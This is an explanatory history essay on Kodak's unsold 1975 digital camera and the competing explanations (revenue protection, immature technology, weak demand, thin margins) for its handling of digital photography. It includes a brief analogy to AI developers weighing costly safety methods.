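# Kodak's unsold digital camera and research that threatens a company's main revenue

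## How Kodak earned its money, and what protecting revenue means

The Eastman Kodak Company of Rochester, New York, dominated amateur photography for most of the twentieth century and earned most of its profit from film. In 1975 one of its engineers built the first portable digital camera, but Kodak did not sell it. Digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in 2002. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, and its name has since become shorthand for a company that failed to act on a technology it helped invent.

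A company may leave its own invention unused to protect revenue or because the invention is not ready. Outsiders see nothing go on sale in either case, but the remedies differ. Competitors or regulators may be able to force a company to release a working product it is holding back, while an unready one needs more research. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar decisions when a method that would make their systems safer would also make them less popular or more expensive to run.

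### Cheap cameras, profitable film

George Eastman, the company's founder, began selling the first Kodak camera in 1888 for $25, loaded with film for 100 pictures. The owner mailed the whole camera back to Kodak and got back paper prints and the reloaded camera. A $5 camera followed in 1895 and a $1 camera in 1900. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) attributes the falling prices to a calculation by Eastman. If Kodak made money only on cameras, he reasoned, there would be no point in selling twice as many for the same total profit. But film would bring in at least as much as the camera over the camera's life, and he believed that "every camera is good for at least twenty spools of film". A camera was therefore worth selling at almost no profit, because its owner would keep buying film.

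Film is a consumable, a product that people buy repeatedly to keep using a device. Kodak kept its model of repeat film sales after Eastman's death. When it released its Instamatic cameras in 1963, at $16 to $110, Time's *Kodak's New Click* compared the drop-in film cartridges to blades in a razor.

Kodak kept earning after customers had taken their pictures, because it sold the chemicals and photographic paper used to develop and print them. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, recalls in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that each roll of film brought a customer into the store three times, to buy it, to drop it off and to collect the prints. People bought other things on each visit, and developing and printing was itself among the top two or three sources of profit for many retailers.

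The most dependable figures for the 1970s come from an antitrust suit against Kodak by Berkey Photo, which processed film and made cameras. The two companies fought over the evidence at a trial that lasted more than six months. Judge Irving Kaufman's opinion for the federal appeals court, *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979), gives the market shares. From 1952 on, Kodak always had at least 82% of American film sales by volume and 88% by revenue, excluding instant film. Kodak's own lawyer told the jury that the company could price film "pretty much without regard to the products of competitors". Kodak also sold about two thirds of amateur cameras, excluding instant and 35-millimeter models.

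Processing is the one stage of photography in which Kodak lost its dominance. Until 1954 it sold color film with developing included in the price, which gave it 96% of color processing. A settlement with the Justice Department ended that practice, and by 1976 Kodak's share was down to 10%. The independent laboratories that took over the work bought their color paper only from Kodak for more than a decade. As rival paper makers arrived, Kodak's share of the color paper market fell from 94% in 1968 to 67% in 1975, but its operating earnings on color paper stayed near their average of 60% of sales. When Kodak introduced a new developing process in 1972, large laboratories had to buy its premixed chemical kits at twice what they would have paid for the ingredients in bulk.

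Film's own margin is harder to pin down. Kamal Munir, a management scholar who studied Kodak for more than a decade, put it close to 70% in the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment* (2012). That is a gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, and he attached no exact year to it. The US Department of Justice, arguing in the 1990s that Kodak still had market power, put the price of its film at twice the marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more roll. The estimate rested on how strongly Kodak's sales responded to price. For a seller that maximizes profit,

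(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity,

where elasticity is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. A price of twice marginal cost makes the left side one half, so the elasticity is 2, and a 1% increase would have lost Kodak about 2% of its film sales. Munir's figure and the government's measure different things in different decades. Both leave at least half the price of a roll after the production cost each one counts.

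Kodak reported company-wide sales of $5.44 billion in 1976 and operating earnings of $1.13 billion, a margin of about 21 percent. The margin lasted because film was very hard to make. Shih describes factories that worked in the dark, laying as many as 24 chemical layers on a plastic base moving at 300 feet per minute. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously.

### What a digital customer would have cost

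Kodak was an incumbent, a firm that already earns substantial revenue in a market that a new technology may change. When an incumbent launches a new product, some buyers are new customers and some would otherwise have bought the firm's older product. Cannibalization happens when sales of the new product replace sales of the older one.

Larry Matteson, a former Kodak executive, told Haq (2012), in *Kodak's New Moment*, that electronic cameras in the late 1970s offered less than 10% of the profit that film did. For a rough calculation, let F be the yearly profit from a film customer, D the yearly profit from a digital customer, and c the share of digital customers who would otherwise have used Kodak film. Each digital customer then changes Kodak's yearly profit by D − cF on average. If D is a tenth of F, selling digital cameras raises profit only when fewer than one in ten buyers would otherwise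 have used Kodak film. With more than 80% of the film market, Kodak could expect that share to be closer to eight in ten, so each digital customer would have cost it about 0.7F a year.

The sum assumes that digital buyers give up film entirely and come from Kodak and its rivals in proportion to their sales. It also assumes that nobody else is about to sell a digital camera, and this matters most. If a competitor will take the customer anyway, Kodak loses F whatever it does, and even a small D is a gain. An incumbent's reason to wait is therefore only as good as its guess about everyone else. (Economists know the underlying disincentive as the replacement effect, after work by Kenneth Arrow in 1962.)

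Revenue protection means delaying, limiting or refusing a new method because it would reduce what the firm already earns. A firm that turns down an invention for some other reason is not protecting revenue, even if it knows that adopting the invention would lose it money.

A method is technically immature when it does not yet work well or cheaply enough for its intended users, whatever the firm's incentives. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, 80% of the film cameras in use in the 1980s had cost less than $50, and they took pictures comparable to those of a digital camera with more than two million pixels. Canon's first electronic still camera, on sale in 1986, cost $2,595 and recorded 380,000 pixels. Such cameras were hopeless for families, but newspapers had a use for them because journalists could send the pictures down a telephone line.

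### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A company may leave an invention unused to protect its revenue, because the technology is immature, because there is no demand for it yet, or because nobody has found a profitable way to sell it. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same decision, and each leaves different evidence.

The best evidence of revenue protection would be a document from the time showing that managers rejected a working product to protect film sales. An expression of worry is much weaker evidence. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, an earlier draft of their history, report that Kodak's founding research director, C.E.K. Mees, told staff working on photocopiers in the 1950s that he hated to see them doing it because it would help others displace film. Kodak sold photocopiers anyway. Mees's remark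 shows that the fear existed at the top of the laboratory long before digital cameras, but not that it affected Kodak's decisions.

The Berkey case shows the kind of evidence that can rule out technical immaturity as the reason for a delay. General Electric had developed a flash device for cameras, the flipflash, and indicated early in 1971 that it could be in full production within two years. Kodak urged delay, and the two companies then signed an agreement that kept the device secret from other camera makers. Kaufman concluded that a jury could have found that General Electric held the flipflash back for two years "without any technological justification". This evidence is persuasive because it combines the manufacturer's own production date with a request to wait. A charge of revenue protection would also need evidence that the device threatened Kodak's main revenue. The delay suited Kodak's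 convenience, but nothing in the episode suggests that the flipflash threatened film.

To judge whether immature technology held Kodak back, the most useful comparison is with firms that had no film to protect. Sony showed a prototype electronic camera, the Mavica, in Tokyo in August 1981. It recorded 279,300 pixels, compared with the equivalent of about ten million for a frame of 35-millimeter film, and Sony expected to charge about $660. Sony took six years to bring it to market, and by the American launch the price was $4,000. Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the delay to poor image quality, high cost and the effort to agree on a standard disk. If a company with no film profits to protect could not sell an acceptable consumer camera in the early 1980s, Kodak's failure to sell one in those years can be explained without a motive to protect film.

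Lack of demand is easy to confuse with immature technology, because a camera can work well and still be of little use to its owner. As late as 1996, a home inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print a full-page color photograph, and no improvement to the camera would have changed that. Sales figures from any maker are better evidence of demand than an incumbent's own opinion that nobody wants the new product. Worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999. Kodak executives liked to tell Munir that people whose house is on fire rescue their photographs first, and he took this as a sign that the company was convincing itself it faced no threat.

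A product can also work and sell without making money. Shih argues that this was the real problem with digital cameras, because suppliers sold the components to anyone, a good engineer could assemble them, and hundreds of companies did. Thin margins or losses across the industry, including among newcomers, would support that explanation. Kodak also failed to profit from a leading product in copiers, a business that did not threaten amateur film. In 1975 it introduced a plain-paper copier that observers considered the best available, and by 1978 it had more than half of the high-volume segment. The copier business still lost about $30 million a year in its first five years because Xerox had a far larger sales and service force.

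Weak margins and revenue protection are the hardest pair of explanations to separate. Matteson remembers Kodak looking for a way into electronic photography that would not speed up the move away from film, and he gives digital's low profit as the background to that stance. One test is whether a firm without film would have accepted the same margin. If it would have, and Kodak refused because film earned ten times as much, Kodak was protecting revenue. If no firm could have survived on that margin, digital was a bad business regardless of film. Vinokurova and Kapoor emphasize a case in between, in which managers used to film's returns may judge every new venture by them. That habit would have counted against copiers too, even though copiers didn't compete with film.

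People who knew the company disagree about how much the fear of cannibalization mattered. Shih calls the charge that Kodak compromised its digital work to protect film "overblown", though he is defending a division he led. Munir, an outsider, says the digital staff were always under pressure because colleagues saw them as taking sales from more lucrative products. Vinokurova and Kapoor, who interviewed 27 decision-makers and studied the archives, conclude that fear of cannibalization cannot by itself explain Kodak's decline. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle whether Kodak held back a particular product. Kodak could have held one back to protect film and still gone bankrupt for other reasons, so each decision needs its own evidence.

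### The same choice for an AI developer

The comparison with AI is an analogy that historians of Kodak have not drawn. A safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm or easier to check. It may reduce the model's performance, use up computing budget or lower usage, and researchers often call this loss an "alignment tax". Developers judge their products partly by metrics such as daily users, return visits or ratings. A developer whose income depends on those numbers may invent a safety method and find that it works but drives some users away. As with Kodak's camera, someone outside the company would see only that the method never appeared, and could ask whether it was unreliable, unwanted, too expensive to run or bad for business. Competition may put the AI developer in a worse position than Kodak. It gave Kodak a reason to adopt digital photography, because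 another firm would sell the cameras if Kodak did not, but a developer that adopts a safety method with a high alignment tax may lose users to a competitor that does without it.

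## The 1975 prototype and why it was not sold

Steve Sasson, a young engineer, and a few technicians built Kodak's first digital camera largely from spare parts. Sasson had joined the research laboratory of Kodak's Apparatus Division in June 1973 with a new master's degree in electrical engineering. He recalls in PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera* that his supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, offered him a choice between modeling the exposure control of a movie camera and getting a charge-coupled device (CCD) to see whether it was useful for anything. A CCD is a chip that turns light into electrical charges, which a circuit can read out as an image. Bell Labs had invented it in 1969, and Fairchild had been selling small ones since 1973.

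Sasson chose the CCD and began building a camera around it in late 1974. He had no budget and little oversight, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Let Curiosity Drive You*, so he scrounged for components. The lens came from a bin of used Super 8 movie camera parts. Three technicians, Rick Osiecki, Bob DeYager and Jim Schueckler, helped him build the electronics. By December 1975 they had a working camera that weighed 8½ pounds, was about the size of a toaster and ran on 16 rechargeable batteries.

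### How the camera took a picture

The chip was a Fairchild type 201, with 100 rows of 100 light-sensitive spots, or 10,000 pixels. Light striking the silicon frees electrical charges, and electrodes on the surface draw them into small regions called potential wells, one at each spot. The more light that reaches a spot, the more charge collects in its well. Circuits then change the voltages on the electrodes in sequence, which moves the charges from well to well until they reach an output. They come out as a series of 10,000 voltage pulses, with the brightest spots giving the tallest pulses.

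The exposure lasted 50 milliseconds. According to Lloyd and Sasson's patent on the design, *Electronic still camera*, the chip collected light for half of its pixels during the first 25 milliseconds and for the other half during the next 25. A converter that Sasson had adapted from a digital voltmeter turned each pulse into a four-bit number, enough for 16 shades of gray. One picture took up 40,000 bits, which the camera held in twelve memory chips of 4,096 bits each. The whole picture was in memory about 75 milliseconds after the exposure began.

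Copying the image to a cassette tape took another 23 seconds, during which the camera could not take a second picture. The tape recorded about 1,700 bits a second, while the converter produced 800,000.

The memory chips were the main improvement on an earlier camera design from Texas Instruments, which recorded on tape directly from the CCD. Because the tape recorded slowly, it took about a second to move the whole picture out of the CCD. Heat frees charges in silicon just as light does, so the wells that stored the picture as charge kept filling in the dark, and the last ones to be emptied collected the most false signal. Lloyd and Sasson avoided this by moving the picture quickly into memory and recording it on tape from there.

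To look at the picture, Sasson moved the cassette to a separate playback unit, which took 23 seconds to read it. The unit stretched the 100 recorded lines to 400 by calculating the ones in between, and sent the result to an ordinary television set. The first person to appear on the screen was Joy Marshall, who worked down the hall. Her dark hair and the pale background were clear, but her face showed up as static. "Needs work," she said, and left. Sasson had reversed the order of the four bits in each brightness value, which left black (0000) and white (1111) unchanged but scrambled most of the grays. Within about an hour he found the mistake and fixed it by swapping some wires.

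Sasson wrote a technical report on the camera in 1976, and Kodak circulated it internally the next year. He called the machine a first attempt at a system that might, "with improvements in technology, substantially impact the way pictures will be taken". The passage that Vinokurova and Kapoor reproduce in their 2022 draft describes a modern camera well. Sasson imagined a small device that would take color pictures in very low light, record sound with them and store them in a removable memory. He expected people to send the pictures over ordinary communication lines. He set a modest resolution goal of pictures at least comparable to those on 110 film, a small format for simple consumer cameras.

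Kodak applied for a patent in May 1977 and received it in December 1978. The patent's title does not include the word "digital". Sasson says he left it out on purpose because people at Kodak associated it with something complicated and far off.

### The reactions, and who recorded them

Throughout 1976 Sasson and Lloyd demonstrated the camera to groups of Kodak managers under the title "Film-less Photography", which Sasson later called one of the most insensitive titles ever chosen. He would photograph people in the room, move the tape to the playback unit and wait for a face to appear on the television. *We Had No Idea*, Sasson's post for Kodak's blog, lists the questions that followed. People asked why anyone would want to view pictures on a television, how they would store them and what an electronic photo album would look like, and he had no answers. They also asked when consumers could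 have such a thing, for which he had an estimate.

Nearly every account of these meetings comes from Sasson himself, about thirty years or more later. In one of the earliest and mildest, he told the Associated Press in 2005 that his demonstrations had met "a lot of curiosity, some annoyance" (The Spokesman-Review ran the story as *Digital, delayed*). He said many people gave reasons why filmless photography would never happen, but others quietly thought it would, in the distant future. In the later PetaPixel interview he put more weight on film, saying managers took the camera as "a very scary look" at the future because the whole company depended on selling light-sensitive materials and he was proposing to use none.

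Sasson has been consistent in his account of why Kodak executives objected to showing photographs on a television. According to PetaPixel's *What Kodak Said About Digital Photography in 1975*, he told The New York Times that they were sure nobody would want to view pictures that way, since prints were cheap and customers had no complaints about them. Sasson found this odd because Kodak sold slide film to families who gathered to look at pictures on a wall. He concedes, though, that American television had only 525 lines, so even a perfect sensor would have given a picture well short of a good print.

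Vinokurova and Kapoor give three reasons why Kodak did not sell the camera: customers were not interested in viewing photographs on a television, the resolution was low, and the cost was high. As evidence, they cite a November 1981 statement by John Robertson, a Kodak general manager, who said electronic systems failed to meet amateurs' needs because of "costs, convenience, quality, and size among others". He said this five years after the demonstrations and a few months after Sony had shown its own electronic camera, when Kodak had good reason to reassure people who sold film. His statement is therefore better evidence of what Kodak was prepared to argue in public in 1981 than of what its managers thought in 1976.

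Vinokurova and Kapoor report in their 2022 draft that Lloyd asked Douglass Harvey, the head of the Apparatus Division, in the late 1970s whether Sasson should go on developing the camera. Harvey reportedly replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." They cite no source for this. Lloyd is not in their list of interviewees, so the remark probably reached them through somebody else, and they left it out of the version they published in 2025. It is still quite believable, because C.E.K. Mees had said much the same about Kodak's photocopier research a generation earlier. If Harvey did say it, he was worried about film but still told Lloyd to carry on.

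### How far the camera was from film

The objection about resolution is the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives. Managers kept asking Sasson when consumers could have a camera like his, so he asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would match a picture on 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They told him a million, or two million for color. He then applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a fairly steady rate, and estimated that a consumer camera was 15 to 20 years away.

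Other estimates of film's resolution from the period are similar or higher. Harvey gave the figure of more than two million pixels for cheap film cameras in a 1981 speech, and the usual estimate for 35-millimeter film was about ten million. Kodak's chief executive, Walter Fallon, claimed in 1982 that a frame of the company's new color film was equivalent to about 18.5 million pixels. Film has no pixels, so these are only rough equivalents, and most of them come from people who sold film.

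If the number of pixels doubles every two years, the time needed to get from the prototype's 10,000 to a target of N is

years = 2 × log₂(N / 10,000).

| Benchmark | Pixels | Multiple of the prototype | Doublings | Years | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 film, black and white | 1 million | 100 | 6.6 | 13 | 1989 |
| Cheap film camera, color | 2 million | 200 | 7.6 | 15 | 1991 |
| 35-millimeter film | 10 million | 1,000 | 10.0 | 20 | 1995 |
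| Fallon's figure for new Kodak film | 18.5 million | 1,850 | 10.9 | 22 | 1997 |

The middle two rows give 15 and 20 years, the two ends of Sasson's range. Some agreement is expected, since both calculations start from the same camera and assume steady doubling. Sasson also remembers using only the two-million target. He would have needed a doubling time of about 2.6 years to get 20 years from that target, unless he just added a margin.

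Kodak's managers may have set too high a standard, since people often accept a worse product if it does something new. Suppose buyers would have settled for a tenth of the detail of a cheap film camera, or 200,000 pixels. The prototype's pixel count would still have had to double 4.3 times, which would have taken until 1984. Sony's Mavica beat that schedule, with about 28 times as many pixels as Sasson's camera, but it was still years from going on sale.

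Pixel counts rose faster than the formula predicts. Kodak had assigned 22 researchers to electronic sensors in 1972, three years before Sasson finished his camera, and in 1986 the company built a chip with 1.4 million pixels. The count had doubled about seven times in eleven years, or once every year and a half. But Kodak's first stationary camera with the new chip cost at least $11,500 and was meant for scientists and factories. Families also needed a reasonably priced camera and a way to see, store and print the pictures, and the formula covers none of these. Sasson says his forecast turned out well "for all the wrong reasons". By his count, Kodak launched its first digital camera 18 years after the prototype.

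### Others working on electronic cameras

*History of the digital camera and digital imaging*, from Digitalkameramuseum, describes an earlier digital camera that Thomas McCord of MIT and James Westphal of Caltech used in Chile in 1971 to photograph Jupiter and a star cluster. It recorded 256 by 256 pixels, more than six times as many as Sasson's, and wrote them to digital tape in about four seconds. Its sensor was a vidicon, a television tube with a silicon target, whereas Sasson used a CCD. The camera weighed 10 kilograms and had to be connected by cable to a rack of electronics. Kodak's claim to a first rests on having put the whole recording system into something a person could carry.

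Willis Adcock of Texas Instruments filed a patent application for an electronic camera in 1972. Lloyd and Sasson set out to avoid the false signal that heat produced in his design. Sony's engineers named Adcock's design as a forerunner of their own camera in *The Electrical Still Camera a New Concept in Photography* (Kihara, Nakamura and colleagues, 1982). By 1975 Bell Labs had an experimental CCD television camera with 496 lines of 475 picture elements. General Electric was developing another solid-state television camera for NASA and finished its report on the work, *Solid State Television Camera (CID)*, in August 1976.

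The closest match to Sasson's idea came from Jon Barrett, an inventor in Sunnyvale, California. In July 1975, five months before Sasson's first picture, he applied for a patent on a camera with a CCD that stored its picture as digital signals. Barrett (1978), in *Instant electronic camera*, proposed printing the picture on a mechanical printer, which would have avoided the objection to television. The patent doesn't prove that anyone built the camera, but it does show that someone outside Kodak had thought of combining a CCD with digital storage.

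These other efforts matter because Sasson's key component was for sale. Any company could buy the same chip from Fairchild, and at least a dozen were making charge-transfer chips of their own, for imaging or for computer memory. Texas Instruments is the most useful comparison. It had no film to protect, and it had an electronic camera design three years before Sasson finished his. It was also selling pocket calculators to the public, and "a calculator with a lens" was how Sasson asked Kodak's managers to picture the camera of the future. If a toaster-sized camera with 10,000 pixels had been a viable consumer product, Texas Instruments was well placed to sell one. The first electronic still video camera to reach the market was Canon's, in 1986. (Bell Labs is a poor comparison, because the government did not allow it to sell devices on the open market.)

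### The story of the hidden invention

Popular accounts usually say that Kodak suppressed the camera. The headline of Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* goes on to claim that his bosses never let it see the light of day. The Victoria and Albert Museum's *5 fun facts about digital cameras* says Sasson was under "strict orders" to keep the technology secret and labels the episode an "epic fail". Digital Camera World's *Kodak didn’t want you to see this and kept this revolutionary camera* says the secrecy lasted 25 years, although it also calls the camera purely a technical exercise.

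The quotation that seems to prove the story, "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it", comes from an interview Sasson gave for The Bend Bulletin's *At Kodak, some old things are new again* (2008), some 32 years after the demonstrations. He attributed it to "management" and named no speaker, so he may well have been summarizing the mood of many meetings. In the same article, Bill Lloyd, then Kodak's chief technology officer, says the company seemed to have developed "antibodies" against anything that might compete with film. Lloyd had been at Kodak for five years, so he was not describing the 1970s from experience.

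Kodak kept some of the work secret. Sasson told students at the Rochester Institute of Technology that he "wasn't allowed to talk about any of this stuff for a long, long time", according to RIT's *Digital camera inventor visits graduate photography class*, and Kodak did not show the prototype in public until 2001. Before it applied for a patent in May 1977, Kodak had the same reason for silence as any company that plans to patent an invention. By the end of 1978 the patent was public, and anyone could read how the camera worked, down to the model number of the Fairchild chip and the layout of the circuits. Kodak still kept the machine itself out of view and did not disclose how seriously it took the idea.

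The camera Sasson built does not support the story's main claim, that Kodak had a product it could have sold. It took a small black-and-white picture every 23 seconds, it needed a second machine and a television to show the pictures, and its CCD was so unstable that sometimes it did not work at all. Even Sasson, who had good reason to promote the camera, told managers at the time that consumers would have to wait 15 to 20 years. The fact-checking site Snopes rates the claim that Kodak hid the invention a "Mixture", largely because the device was not ready and had no real market in 1975.

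Snopes quotes a much more damaging report from The New York Times, that Kodak's marketing department told Sasson it could sell the camera but wouldn't, because that would hurt film sales. The Business Insider article draws on the same report but says the department resisted a different camera, which Sasson and a colleague built in 1989. Readers who see the remark in a story about 1975 naturally assume it refers to the toaster-sized prototype.

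A better criticism of Kodak is that it could have worked harder on the technology. The sensor group had 22 people, while the research staff in Rochester numbered 1,669 in 1970, including 548 chemists and 28 electrical engineers. The group produced its first working sensor in 1979, and two years later Kodak put it into a $110,000 industrial movie camera. Sasson's own prototype took its last picture around the end of 1976, and Digitalkameramuseum's *Kodak Prototype (1975)* records that nobody had altered the camera since its completion, although work on the playback unit had continued. A firm that didn't sell film might have spent more. But a small group is roughly what one would expect for a technology that its own inventor thought was 15 to 20 years away, and nothing from the 1970s shows a manager cutting the work back to protect film.

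This camera's technical immaturity is enough to explain why Kodak did not sell it. Families also had no convenient way to view or print its pictures, which strengthened the case against selling it. Some managers clearly disliked the harm it might do to the film business, and that may have made the decision more welcome, but a company with no film business would have made the same decision.

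## Forecasts of film's decline and the products that combined film with digital

Vinokurova and Kapoor report in their 2022 draft that in 1978, two years after Sasson showed his camera to Kodak's managers, others at the company forecast that digital technology would replace film at some point in the 2000s. They cite no document for this and do not name the forecasters, although former employees did share forecasting models with them. If their account is right, the forecasts were excellent, because digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in 2002.

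The forecast was little help to Kodak's managers in deciding when to act. The change was at least 22 years away, and "the 2000s" covered ten years. A company that stopped investing in film in 1980 because of such a forecast would have given up two decades of its best profits. Three years after the forecast, one of Kodak's managers tried to find out when the company would need to act.

### Barabba's study

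Vince Barabba was Kodak's head of market intelligence in 1981. Around the time Sony showed its first electronic camera, one of Kodak's largest retail photofinishers (businesses that develop and print customers' film) asked him whether it should worry about digital photography. With the support of Kodak's chief executive, Barabba began a large research project. He tells the story in his book *The Decision Loom*. Chunka Mui, his colleague at a consulting firm, retold it in *How Kodak Failed* shortly before Kodak's bankruptcy.

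Barabba's researchers compared film with digital photography and estimated adoption curves, which show how the share of people using a product grows over time. They examined what digital equipment would cost, how good its images and prints would be, and whether cameras, displays and printers would work together. A problem with any one of these could delay adoption, since few families would buy even a cheap camera that took sharp pictures if no printer worked with it.

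The researchers concluded that digital photography could eventually replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. One of their milestones was a one-million-pixel camera, which they expected to be a tipping point.

Barabba was right that digital photography threatened film and that film was safe for a while, but Mui is generous about the timing when he calls the conclusions "remarkably accurate". Kodak's laboratory passed a million pixels in 1986, long before families could afford the technology, and worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999. If Barabba meant that digital would be a serious competitor by 1991, ten years after 1981, he was most of a decade early, and the 1978 forecast was closer.

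Expecting the change too soon can also cause problems. George Fisher, who came from Motorola to run Kodak in 1993, told Vinokurova and Kapoor that the company had thought digital would arrive fast. When it didn't, he said, "we had to come up with an interim strategy".

### What Sony and Canon could sell

Sony and Canon had no film sales to protect, so their electronic cameras show roughly what was possible while Kodak was supposed to be preparing for film's decline.

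Sony's Mavica, the prototype shown in August 1981, was named for "magnetic video camera". It recorded an analog signal instead of numbers, so it was closer to a video camera that took one frame at a time than to Sasson's prototype. A two-inch floppy disk held up to 50 pictures, which had slightly less detail than an ordinary television broadcast. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, Sony expected to charge $660 for the camera, $220 for a device to show the pictures on a television, and $2.60 for each disk.

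That autumn Kodak's president, Colby Chandler, told securities analysts that a sensor with a million pixels, nearly four times as many as the Mavica had, could make an acceptable 3-by-5-inch print. He was there to defend film, but a print that small was a modest standard for an electronic camera to meet.

Canon beat Sony to market in July 1986 with the 380,000-pixel RC-701. The camera cost $2,595, the viewer $2,695, the color printer $6,500 and the transceiver, which sent pictures by telephone, $19,900. A family that wanted only to view and print its pictures would have paid $11,790, and the full system cost $31,690. Popular Photography's reviewers thought the prints were about as good as photographs on low-quality newsprint, which was good enough for newspapers, one of the intended groups of customers.

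Canon also made film cameras, so it had something to lose from electronic ones. But both companies failed to sell electronic cameras to families, which fits the prediction in Barabba's study that film would be safe for some years. Kodak's critics quote that part of the study least.

Kodak entered the same market in 1987 with the broadest line of still-video equipment of any manufacturer. It sold two machines for recording and playing electronic pictures, a stand that converted prints and slides, and a transceiver with an advanced compression method. In 1989 the transceiver got pictures from Tiananmen Square to CBS News in New York despite a Chinese block on satellite video.

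Kodak had also developed a camera for this system but never marketed it. Vinokurova and Kapoor give no reason for the decision. Kodak may have wanted to protect its film sales, since the camera was the part of the system that took pictures without film. But a company with no film business might well have dropped it too, because the market for such cameras had already shifted from families to newspapers, and Kodak's camera, with about 280,000 pixels, would have been worse than Canon's.

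### Electronics added to film

Kodak's main answer to the Mavica was a hybrid system in which customers would still take pictures on film but handle them electronically afterwards. At the Photokina trade show in 1982, the company demonstrated a prototype viewer that scanned film and displayed the pictures on a television. Users could zoom in, crop the picture and correct its colors, then send the edited version to a photofinisher for printing. Kodak later built two products on the idea, Photo CD and a picture-printing kiosk for shops.

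Hybrids appealed to Kodak because they were the only kind of digital product that preserved its film profits. By Larry Matteson's estimate of digital profits, a family that switched to an electronic camera brought Kodak less than a tenth of the profit that a film customer did. A family that bought a hybrid product still brought in the full amount, plus any profit on the new equipment.

In their 2022 draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor suggest that the 1982 demonstration "arguably" kept other manufacturers out of electronic cameras until 1986. This is hard to believe, because Sony's troubles with quality, cost and the disk standard adequately explain its delay, and a viewer for film pictures would not have affected any of them.

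The same strategy worked better in the movie business. When Sony promoted video to filmmakers, Kodak developed Cineon, a system for scanning motion-picture film and editing it digitally. Directors kept their film cameras and got the convenience of digital editing, and Disney used the system to restore *Snow White*. Kodak went on selling both the film that directors shot and the copies that theaters projected. Movie film made up a large part of what Kodak's film factories produced, so losing it would have spread their fixed costs over less film and made every roll of snapshot film more expensive to manufacture.

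### Photo CD

Kodak announced Photo CD in September 1990 and began selling it in 1992. A customer took pictures on ordinary film and left the roll with a photofinisher, who developed it, scanned the negatives and wrote the images to a compact disc. The customer got back the negatives and a disc that could hold 100 pictures. A special player showed them on a television.

Vinokurova and Kapoor give the size of each Photo CD image as about 18 megapixels, which is probably a slip for 18 megabytes. At three bytes per pixel, one for each primary color, 18 megabytes is six million pixels. This agrees with their other figure, that a Photo CD image had 16 times the resolution of a television picture. A still-video frame of 380,000 pixels was about as detailed as a television picture, and 16 times 380,000 is about six million. A compact disc held around 650 megabytes, so Kodak had to compress each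 image to roughly a third of its size to fit 100 on a disc.

In 1992 a family with a cheap film camera could have digital pictures with many times the detail of pictures from an electronic camera like Canon's. USA Today's reporter called the pictures "stunningly sharp and crisp", and a New York Times columnist said the prints looked like photographs instead of bad, dotty reproductions. Kay Whitmore, then Kodak's chief executive, told shareholders that the quality was "superior to even the most advanced electronic still photography systems". According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, Kodak hoped that because of this quality, buyers would find the pictures from competitors' cameras unacceptable.

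Families did not want Kodak's Photo CD. The players cost several hundred dollars, and sales dropped quickly after the first weeks. One San Diego shop sold more than 125 in August 1992 and fewer than 50 in November. Home computers were starting to come with CD drives, which left little need for a separate television player. Designers, museums and publishers adopted the format, but much of the profit went to the specialist laboratories that served them. Software companies disliked paying royalties to support it, and in 1995 Kodak opened the format to others.

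Every Photo CD required a roll of film and a trip to the photofinisher, so Kodak kept all its usual income from each customer. The product never had enough customers to affect film sales much. The kiosks, which reached American shops in 1997, were the only Kodak hybrid product that made a profit.

### Advantix

Kodak launched a new kind of film, Advantix, in 1996. It was Kodak's brand of the Advanced Photo System, which the company had developed with Fujifilm, Canon, Minolta and Nikon. The film had a magnetic layer on which the camera could record information such as the date. In its 1995 annual report, which Vinokurova and Kapoor quote, Kodak called the system the most impressive achievement "since the advent of color film" and cited more than 22,000 survey interviews in eleven countries. Vinokurova and Kapoor list an Advantix camera at $195, when an Olympus 35-millimeter camera cost $82.

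Kodak had brought out new film formats for decades before it had to worry about digital cameras. The Instamatic came in 1963, the Pocket Instamatic in 1972 and the disc camera in 1982, and each sold at least 25 million units within seven years. Each new format gave people a reason to buy another camera and keep using film. Advantix looks like the next in this series, but by then Kodak did have to worry about digital cameras.

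Mui says that Kodak spent more than $500 million to develop and launch Advantix, which flopped, and that the company wrote off almost the entire cost. Vinokurova and Kapoor could not give a sales figure for the cameras, so it is hard to say how many rolls of film Kodak sold as a result of the spending.

Mui's best-known complaint is about the Advantix Preview, a camera that showed each picture on a screen and let the user choose how many prints to order. He reasonably asks why anyone would buy a digital camera and still pay for film and prints. But he places the Preview at the 1996 launch, and it seems to have appeared several years later. The annual report's description of the original system includes magnetic film but no digital preview.

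### Did Kodak waste its ten years?

Mui argues that Kodak did little with the ten years Barabba said it had, except use digital technology to prop up film. He points out that in 1989 the board chose Whitmore, who had risen through the film business, over Phil Samper, who understood digital technology better. Whitmore promised to keep Kodak closer to film and photographic chemicals. Fisher, who replaced Whitmore, later said that Kodak had regarded digital photography as the enemy, "an evil juggernaut" that would kill film and paper.

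Barabba (2018), in *Learning by revisiting assumptions*, argues that Kodak could have led the industry into mass-market digital photography by speeding up development of its own digital camera, buying companies with leading technology and putting people who understood digital in charge. In his view, it had the resources to do all three.

Both men are wrong if they mean that Kodak spent too little. Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, estimated in July 1992 that electronic photography was costing the company $200 million to $400 million a year in operating losses. He called the effort a "10-year panic" and complained that Kodak had wasted the decade by doing too much. Shih is right that Kodak's managers saw the change coming, as the two forecasts show.

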